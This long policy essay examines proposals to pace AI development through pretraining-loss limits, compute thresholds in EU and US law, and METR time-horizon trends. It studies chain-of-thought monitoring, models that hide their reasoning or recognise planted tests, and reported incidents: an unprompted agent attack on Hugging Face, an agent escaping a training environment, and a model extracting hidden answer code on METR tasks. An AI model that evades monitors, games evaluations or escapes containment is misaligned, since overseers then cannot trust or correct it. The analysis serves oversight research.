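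A common limit therefore requires testing every model on the same text, which none of them has seen in training. Ivanov compared open-weight models using only material that had appeared after all of them were trained, and adjusted for their tokenizers. Once developers know the text, it can leak into their training data, so somebody would have to keep it secret or replace it regularly.

OpenAI's own series may not be entirely consistent. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the chart does not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, an uncorrected chart would understate the progress between those two models. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, partly because OpenAI measured loss on code, which recent models train on more heavily.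 Ivanov's results weaken this objection, since they changed little when loss was measured on web text or miscellaneous text instead. But they come from other companies' models, so the objection may still hold for OpenAI's.

### Same loss, different abilities

The strongest evidence against using loss alone comes from the years before 2026. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, pretraining hardly advanced in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In that time OpenAI's models learned to reason at length and improved enormously. Nearly all of this progress came from training after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

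Kaplan made the same point with pairs of models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply, gives the figures. The scores are from Anthropic's version of the capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss barely changed. At the rate Anthropic's models improved before 2026, that gain would have taken about a year and a half. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. The pattern was similar but smaller for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

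Pachocki said that surprising new capabilities emerge mainly through progress on compression, which is the same thing as lower loss. This claim fits 2026, when the loss fell steeply and the mathematics results arrived, but it fits 2023 to 2025 badly unless long reasoning is not counted as a surprising new capability.

There is also a theoretical reason for caution about relying on loss. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a paper from January 2026, proves that if a model of the usual design predicts any one sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence on which it has very low perplexity (the exponential of the loss) and is still wrong. The paper also shows that choosing models by perplexity does not always select the more accurate one, since a change in confidence can outweigh a change in accuracy. The proof establishes that such cases exist, but not that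 they are common enough to affect a loss limit in practice.

Ivanov tried to measure how much of recent progress a limit on loss would miss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and fitted:

score = b₀ + b₁·loss + b₂·release date

The coefficient b₂, the yearly gain in score among models with equal loss, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the gain at fixed loss was 52% of the total. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores.

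A safety planner needs to know how long a limit would delay dangerous models. If models become dangerous 20 points above today's best, they would get there in 18 months at 13.3 points a year. With the loss frozen, they would improve by 6.9 points a year and take about 35 months, a delay of 17 months. Across Ivanov's interval for b₂, the delay ranges from 9 to 32 months.

Even that may be too hopeful, because the developers of these 19 models were not working under a limit. If they could no longer improve pretraining, they would move researchers and chips into later training, and progress at fixed loss would speed up. Ivanov therefore says that a limit could at most halve the rate of progress, if his results apply to closed models at all. However, Ord estimated in 2025 that reinforcement learning gives poor returns on compute. If he was right, developers would gain less than they hoped by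 moving more compute there.

### What developers would do under a limit

Kaplan also worried about this shift into reinforcement learning for safety reasons. Reinforcement learning takes place in training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic has thousands of them, and a badly built one can reward a model for cheating. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, Kaplan said there was evidence that faulty environments had contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on pretraining alone could therefore push developers towards the stage of training that is more likely to make models act against people's intentions. This argument depends on how much risk each stage adds for the same gain in ability, but the evidence shows only that reinforcement learning can go wrong.

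His other objection was that developers could easily avoid the limit by changing their training methods, or the format of the test, so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives zero probability to a letter that occurs there, but it could be as capable as any other model. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thought loss was still harder to manipulate than most other measures. An auditor with access to the model might catch the cruder tricks by training it briefly on similar text and checking whether the loss dropped suddenly.

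A limit also lets developers keep improving their methods while they wait. Lorica lists this among the problems with limiting pretraining, and Zach Stein-Perlman raised it in a reply to Davidmanheim. If algorithms become three times as efficient during a year under the limit, the first model trained afterwards gets the whole improvement at once. Stein-Perlman would rather limit compute directly or require a delay before deployment.

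Besides loss, Kaplan proposed tracking the overall ability of fully trained models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A measure of overall ability would have caught o3. But Anthropic had difficulty judging Claude Mythos Preview, which shows how uncertain measures of overall ability and research speedup can be. The ability to evade monitoring is the most directly related to the danger, and probably the hardest to measure in a model that can tell when it is being tested.

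Loss has advantages over these alternatives. Developers can measure it during pretraining, so a limit can stop the run, whereas most tests of ability need a finished model. Lorica notes that it has also remained useful while benchmarks have become obsolete. Unlike a compute threshold, it reflects gains from better algorithms. It does so whether people or machines made those gains, so developers would avoid the dispute over causes that complicates Anthropic's doubling test. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to build limits around.

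These advantages are a reason to keep loss as one of two limits. The other would be a score for the fully trained model, and training would stop at whichever limit was reached first. Pachocki wrote that the common limits would use "perplexity and other measurements", so he and Kaplan may disagree more about which measure should be primary than about the design.

### The other pacing plans of autumn 2026

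Pachocki's proposal was one of several that autumn for slowing AI development without stopping it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

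Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, coordination among democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian ones. Most safety frameworks lack an independent person who can see whether a company keeps its commitments, and the evaluators would fill that role. But Amodei cites the evidence that persuaded him to slow down as a reason for the plan, without making it a rule within the plan. None of the three steps, as he lists them, includes a finding that would slow the pace further or allow it to rise.

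On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The White House was considering making it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Controls and audits can reveal that a company has broken its own rules, but they do not set a pace for development, so a change in the trend would not tighten or loosen them.

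Amodei became more specific in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. Under one proposal, a developer could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend this period substantially. The plan can therefore become stricter, but at the agency's discretion rather than in response to an observation specified in advance. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That is the most drastic revision in any of these plans, but he did not say what would lead Anthropic to reach that conclusion.

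Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculated that if models that nobody can stop are six generations away, the promise would delay the catastrophe by 84 days.

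The effect of the wait depends mostly on its length relative to the time between models. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every 90 days. A 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of research for about a sixth of that time. A 90-day wait keeps it out until its successor is finished, so the developer can build each model with help only from models at least two generations older. That would change how AI research works, while a 14-day wait would mostly change its schedule. Anthropic calls its 14-day wait an experiment, but its commitment doesn't specify any result that would lead it to lengthen or end the wait.

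Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up Pachocki's idea on 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the essay does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

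Of all these plans, the one by Altman and Brockman and the one by Pachocki come closest to naming the evidence that would justify loosening them, but neither identifies what would justify tightening them. OpenAI has an example to work from. In September, it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a closed training environment. A shared rule could require every developer to do the same after such an escape, and to set the next limit at a higher loss.

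### Monitoring, and the milestone that depends on it

Pachocki's example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it answers, and a monitor, usually another AI model, checks that text for signs of planned deception or cheating. The method works only if the model has to write down its plans to carry them out, and if the text accurately reflects what the model is doing.

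Both assumptions were weakening by late 2026. Researchers at OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute reported that models could increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and had become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals when asked to. OpenAI's researchers also found that the ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining.

Pachocki could make a better argument from that last finding than from his forecast of unnamed capabilities. Loss is a poor guide to what a finished model can do, as GPT-4o and o3 show. But if silent reasoning grows mainly with pretraining, loss may be a reasonable guide to when people can no longer monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. A limit on loss would then protect the monitors that everyone relies on now, even if models kept becoming more capable.

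Unlike the original forecast, this claim is easy to test. Developers could plant known misbehaviour in a series of trial runs and measure how much of it the monitors catch. Suppose they agree that monitors must catch 90%, and set the limit at a loss of 0.70 because they expect monitors to meet that target at any loss down to 0.70. If the monitors catch only 80% in a model at 0.76, that expectation was wrong, and the developers should move the limit to a higher loss. If silent reasoning improves after reinforcement learning while the loss stays the same, loss is the wrong measure for this purpose too.

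The same test could define the milestone. A new monitoring method would pass if it caught 90% of planted misbehaviour in models at the limit, and developers could then go past the limit. Without such a standard, the companies that want to continue would also decide whether the new method was good enough. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, in which case a limit meant to be temporary could last for years. Developers would be under great pressure to declare the milestone met.

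A high catch rate could also mislead the evaluators. If a model recognises the planted cases as tests, it may reason openly there and conceal its reasoning elsewhere. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls. Before anyone relied on the result to lift a limit, the evaluators would have to show that the model could not tell the planted cases from ordinary work.

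## Compute thresholds in European and American law

A limit on pretraining loss would bind only the developers who agreed to it. Legislators have set thresholds on training compute instead. The European Union's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York use 10^26. These laws rely on compute continuing to separate the models that need scrutiny from those that don't, but none of them specifies a measurable event that would force anyone to revise its threshold.

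### What each threshold does

The EU's AI Act singles out general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* includes any model with high-impact capabilities. The law presumes a model has these capabilities if its total training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

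The Act allows for models that the threshold misclassifies. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

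California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, used the same number but covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. It also covered some models made by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

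President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No known model had crossed the threshold by the end of 2024, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025).

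### Who can change the numbers, and when

| Law | Who can change the threshold | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects | The Commission's judgment that a change is necessary |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, advised by the state's Department of Technology | A yearly review, first due by 1 January 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | The legislature | Nothing specified |
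| Executive Order 14110, revoked | The Secretary of Commerce | The Secretary's judgment |

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" for it "to reflect the state of the art". Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, but the Commission judges when a change is necessary. The clause gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments, so the Commission could cite it to either lower or raise the threshold. Better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 FLOP more capable, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper, so more small companies cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

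California law schedules reviews of its compute threshold but doesn't specify what evidence would require changing it. The Department of Technology must consider new evidence and whether developers can easily tell in advance if the law covers them. It then sends recommendations to the legislature, which doesn't have to follow them. If a dangerous model appears below the threshold in February, the next review may be almost a year away.

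California once considered a threshold that would have covered models trained with less and less compute as algorithms improved. A May 2024 draft of SB 1047, a stricter bill that the governor later vetoed, covered any model likely to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. But developers would have had to predict their models' scores before training, which is much harder than counting operations, and the legislature removed the wording from the final bill.

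European governments have mostly pressed for a higher threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but gave less priority to the other criteria for systemic risk. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July left the threshold at 10^25.

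In October, Anthropic sent US lawmakers a draft federal bill that would cover models above 10^25 FLOP, which it treats as frontier models. The investor David Sacks objected that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model above the threshold only if it also posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of extreme harm, such as more than $1 billion in damage.

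### The case for compute as a first filter

A regulator has to choose which models to examine before it knows what they can do. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute suits this purpose better than any other available measure. A developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance and calculate it easily afterwards. A company that rents out chips can confirm the figure without revealing how the model works. Cheating is hard because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. And since compute is expensive, a high threshold exempts small companies.

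Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models, and then use the test results to decide which safeguards each model needs. They do not claim that compute measures danger well. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do little more than some paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is a much more serious error, because nobody has to test it.

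They also accept that regulators will need other metrics to the extent that scaling laws stop holding and compute becomes a worse proxy. They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, partly because later training usually used about 1% as much, and at most about 14% in the cases they knew. That premise no longer holds. A year later, the two stages may have used equal compute for Grok 4. The EU and California had avoided this problem by including later training in the total.

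### Why total compute has become less informative

Counting later training does not solve the problem, because some operations improve a model far more than others. Epoch AI, in a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1. Its best guess is that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o, with reasoning training that probably used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. The score on graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 also reasons for longer. On hard mathematics problems, it rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI believes the same amount of extra pretraining would have barely changed the scores. A developer could therefore spend 9 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining and another 9 × 10^23 on reasoning, make a similar gain and remain just below the EU threshold.

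The second problem Epoch AI identifies is that much of the relevant compute may not appear in the total. In distillation, a student model gets much of its ability from compute spent on a teacher model. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to tenfold when a developer reuses an existing model in this way. Developers also use a lot of compute on reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and regulators usually leave that compute out too.

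The third problem is that a model can do more after training if it is given a web browser, a place to run code and instructions for using them. OpenAI's o3 scored much higher with tools than without them, although its training compute was the same.

Epoch AI notes that regulators could account for better pretraining algorithms by periodically updating the threshold. But if the training process itself changes, a new number may not be enough, because nobody knows how much each kind of compute contributes. In 2025, a group of experts convened by California's governor advised legislators to provide both for changing the values of thresholds and for revising or replacing the metrics. SB 53 draws on the group's recommendations, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The law's annual review covers the whole definition of a frontier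 model, so the department could recommend either kind of change. The Commission can also add benchmarks to the EU's criteria, but for 2026 it gave priority to updating the number.

### Replacing training with inference

A developer can also make up for less training by letting the model reason for longer. Toby Ord discussed what this means for regulation in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), using a rule of thumb:

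effective orders of magnitude = orders of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of inference

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times as much inference compute as usual, the rule adds 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude. The model then performs like one trained with 10^26.8 FLOP, which is well above California's threshold, although its actual training compute is a tenth of the EU threshold.

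Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using two to three orders of magnitude more inference compute usually saves about two orders of magnitude of training compute. For mathematics and coding, five to six orders more inference compute saves three to four orders of training compute. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, compared benchmark results across models in August. To reach 70% on the graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. He concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute takes 1.4 orders more inference compute. His token counts imply a somewhat lower figure, about 1.2 orders, since 1.6 million is about 14 times 111,300. The true figure may be lower still, because a smaller model usually needs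 less compute for each token.

These estimates are close to one another and to Ord's rule, which implies a ratio of about 1.4. The sources disagree about how far inference compute can substitute for training compute. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off after a certain number of tokens in every period he examined, and that models trained with more compute did better at any given inference budget. If so, a small model could never catch up completely, however long it reasoned. Ord had recognized such plateaus as the main limit on his argument, but expected developers to find ways past them. On most of the benchmarks Ruiloba Portilla studied, the number of tokens that models could use productively grew over time.

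His analysis covers only single runs, but repeated attempts may matter more for misuse. An attacker looking for a security flaw can run a model thousands of times, check each result automatically and keep the one that works. Ord made the related point that using 100,000 times the normal inference compute for every user would be impractical, but somebody could afford it for a few important tasks.

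If regulators added inference compute to the total, the same model would move above or below the threshold depending on how a customer used it, but the laws classify models before anyone uses them. Ord suggests a lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training lets them benefit from long reasoning. This would cover more of the models the laws are meant to cover, but the law would have to define that kind of training clearly.

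### A ban at 10^24 FLOP

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has proposed a much stricter international agreement with far lower thresholds. It would halt the development of superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22 FLOP, obtain approval for them and accept oversight. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training.

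Because the agreement is a ban and not a filter, substituting inference compute for training compute threatens it more directly. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a model trained legally with 10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^26 if it used 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute. Such a model might be what the agreement is supposed to prevent. Ruiloba Portilla, who wrote his analysis during a fellowship with MIRI's team, thinks the plateaus make this less likely but says the thresholds should allow for such jumps.

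Ruiloba Portilla is more worried about developers using long reasoning during training. A model reasons at length to produce good answers, a new model learns to give those answers directly, and the developer repeats the cycle. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in a similar way. Each new model could be better than the last without being larger. Producing the answers is also becoming cheaper. He estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one index falls about 73-fold a year, although his alternative calculations range from 27-fold to 32,000-fold. He found no direct evidence that developers have completed such a cycle.

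Two features of the proposal would help. It would restrict dangerous AI research as well as large training runs, which should slow the improvement of algorithms. Overseers would also see every declared run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, so they could test whether models trained with more compute still score higher with no limit on how long any of them can reason. If models near 10^23 FLOP began to match those near 10^24, the assumption behind the ban would be failing while overseers could still observe both groups. Under the EU and Californian laws, regulators do not routinely see models just below the threshold.

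### A threshold with an expiry date

As an illustration, suppose that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The time until a given performance takes a tenth of the compute is:

years = ln(10) / ln(yearly efficiency gain)

If training efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given result falls tenfold in about 2.1 years, so a result that takes 10^25 FLOP today will then take 10^24. The same fall takes 2.5 years if efficiency doubles every nine months, and 1.1 years at Anthropic's estimate of 8.4-fold a year, which includes gains from later training.

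A threshold set exactly where danger begins will therefore be too high almost at once, so the regulator needs a margin. The formula estimates how long that margin will last. Suppose that in January 2027 a regulator believes danger begins at 10^26 FLOP and sets the threshold at 10^25. If efficiency triples each year, dangerous models should start to appear below the threshold in about February 2029. If the regulator's 80% range for the rate is twofold to fourfold a year, the corresponding range for how long the margin lasts is 20 to 40 months.

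The regulator can now say in advance that its forecast fails if, before September 2028, a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matches the dangerous models on a secret set of dangerous tasks. Twice a year, an independent institute tests the most capable models below the threshold. If one matches the dangerous models in March 2029, the threshold has expired roughly on schedule, and the regulator replaces it as planned. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP matches them in January 2028, efficiency has improved 11-fold in one year and the forecast has failed.

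Lowering the threshold might not work. To last two years at that rate, a new threshold would have to be about 120 times lower than the compute at which danger now begins, or roughly 7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is about an eighth of what DeepMind used for Chinchilla in 2022, so the law would cover many ordinary models. Heim and Koessler warn that a threshold covering many small developers burdens them and makes supervision costly.

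The right revision depends on how the model caught up. The institute could test the model twice, once with a normal inference budget and once with the largest budget any customer can buy. *The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, proposes testing models at their maximum budget and requiring developers to declare that maximum. If the model matches the dangerous ones even on a normal budget and without a stronger teacher, the regulator should lower the threshold. If it needs the large budget, the regulator should add a rule about inference. If it learned from a stronger model, the regulator should count some of the teacher's compute.

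DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about a third of the EU threshold, and matched o1's reported performance. Caparelli Piochi treats this as proof that ability no longer tracks compute. It is a strong warning, but it would not meet the condition above, because the comparison used general benchmarks instead of dangerous tasks and OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for o1. A regulator should choose reference models whose compute it knows, and test them before it sets the threshold.

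The AI Act already provides a simpler way to count the threshold's errors. The Commission identifies a false positive each time it accepts a provider's argument that its model poses no systemic risk, and a false negative each time it designates a model below 10^25 FLOP because of its capabilities. It could commit to revising the threshold after, say, five false positives in a year or one false negative. At present it can handle any number of exceptions one by one without changing the threshold. The commitment would work only if somebody regularly tested models below the threshold, because the Commission cannot designate a model whose capabilities nobody has noticed.

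### How many models the law covers

The number of covered models is easier to track than their abilities. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10^26 (both 90% ranges).

Pistillo and Villalobos put the number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP at about 20 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. If the number grows by a constant percentage each year from 20 to within the forecast range, it would have been 25 to 28 in June 2025 and would be about 45 to 78 at the end of 2026. Epoch AI's count was slightly higher than this, but not by enough to refute the forecast. Many developers do not disclose their compute, so a few models near the threshold could belong on either side. The AI Act requires the Commission to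 publish a list of models with systemic risk, which could provide a better count.

A count above the range would suggest that large training runs had become affordable sooner than expected, for example because the world's computing capacity had grown faster. The regulator would then have to decide whether the additional models were dangerous or whether the threshold had become too low to be useful. A count below the range would mean that fewer companies faced the extra duties, but it could also mean that developers were achieving the same abilities through distillation and longer reasoning, in which case the law would miss models it was meant to cover. In either case, the regulator should test models on both sides of the threshold before changing it.

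Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the workload manageable, but the threshold would rise with the largest run even if a dangerous model took as little compute to train as before. If the largest run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, a new model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would no longer be covered, although it could do as much harm as a model trained with the same compute when the threshold was lower.

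### Certainty for developers

Companies have a good argument for a fixed threshold. They plan large training runs months ahead, and the AI Act's recitals assume that a provider will know in advance whether it will cross the threshold, because it has to allocate the compute before training. A moving threshold could impose duties on a company that had none when it started training. Bertuzzi describes the Commission's decision as a test of how well adaptability fits with legal predictability.

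However, the present EU rule offers less certainty than it seems to, because the Commission can change the number when it considers a change necessary, and companies can't tell when that will be or whether the number will go up or down. With a published refutation condition, they could follow the test results and see a change coming. The regulator could also promise to apply a new threshold only to training runs that begin at least six months after the threshold is announced. Some developers would hurry to start runs under the old rule, but in the EU the Commission could still individually designate the most dangerous of the resulting models.

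California's Department of Technology is due to make its first recommendations on the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027. It could recommend a measurable condition for changing the threshold, as well as say whether 10^26 is still the right number. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that the state's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

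## Timelines drawn from capability trends

A timeline can be made without using compute. The best-known AI timelines extend the trend in models' abilities over calendar time, usually measured by the length of the software tasks they can complete. In 2026 this trend exceeded most forecasts, and the strongest models became too capable for the tests used to measure it.

### How METR measures a time horizon

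A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate. METR introduced the measure in March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. An AI agent (a model with tools for writing and running code) then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

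P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%. With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an 80% horizon of half an hour.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. A model also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5's horizon was about two and a quarter hours, but it always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third. The people METR timed also knew little about each project beforehand. An eight-hour horizon therefore corresponds to a day's work by a new contractor, and an experienced employee might need much less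 time.

In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the trend.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
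| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years, but at different rates. Suppose a forecaster had promised to revise a timeline if the doubling time since 2023 fell below 150 days. METR's update would have met that condition without any model improving, mainly because the tasks had changed. A refutation condition based on time horizons therefore has to specify the version of the test.

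### Where the measure gives out

METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from under 3 hours to just over 12. The interval is wide because long tasks are scarce. Only 31 tasks took people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3. He could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and METR would be underestimating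 growth.

Equal multiples of the time horizon also may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 26 models and found that tasks barely get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This easy stretch does not explain the recent speedup, because growth did not slow once models were past it. On METR's figures, the horizon doubled about every five and a half months between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (one hour), and then about every four months up to Opus 4.5.

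By spring 2026 the best models had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. METR warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable, and according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five of the 228 tasks are that long. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it also detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The lowest and highest are about 18 months of progress apart if horizons double every four months.

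METR extended the measure in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The trend is therefore a better guide to how well the strongest models of late 2026 do work that a computer can check than to how well they choose what to work on.

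### From a trend to a date

To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon counts as full automation and whether the doubling time will shrink. Suppose the 80% horizon is three hours, which the best models reached in April 2026, and full automation requires a horizon of 2,000 hours, or one working year. Getting there takes 9.4 doublings, which is a little over three years at four months each. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in 25 months and becomes infinite in 40. The choice between these assumptions changes the date by about a year, and a few past measurements cannot clearly show which is right.

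*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, extrapolated an accelerating trend. It depicted a takeoff during 2027, from full automation of coding to superintelligence. The scenario included many numerical predictions so that they could be checked later. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measured quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They calculated that at this pace the takeoff would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to delay it further. They later raised their estimate of the pace from 65% to about 75%.

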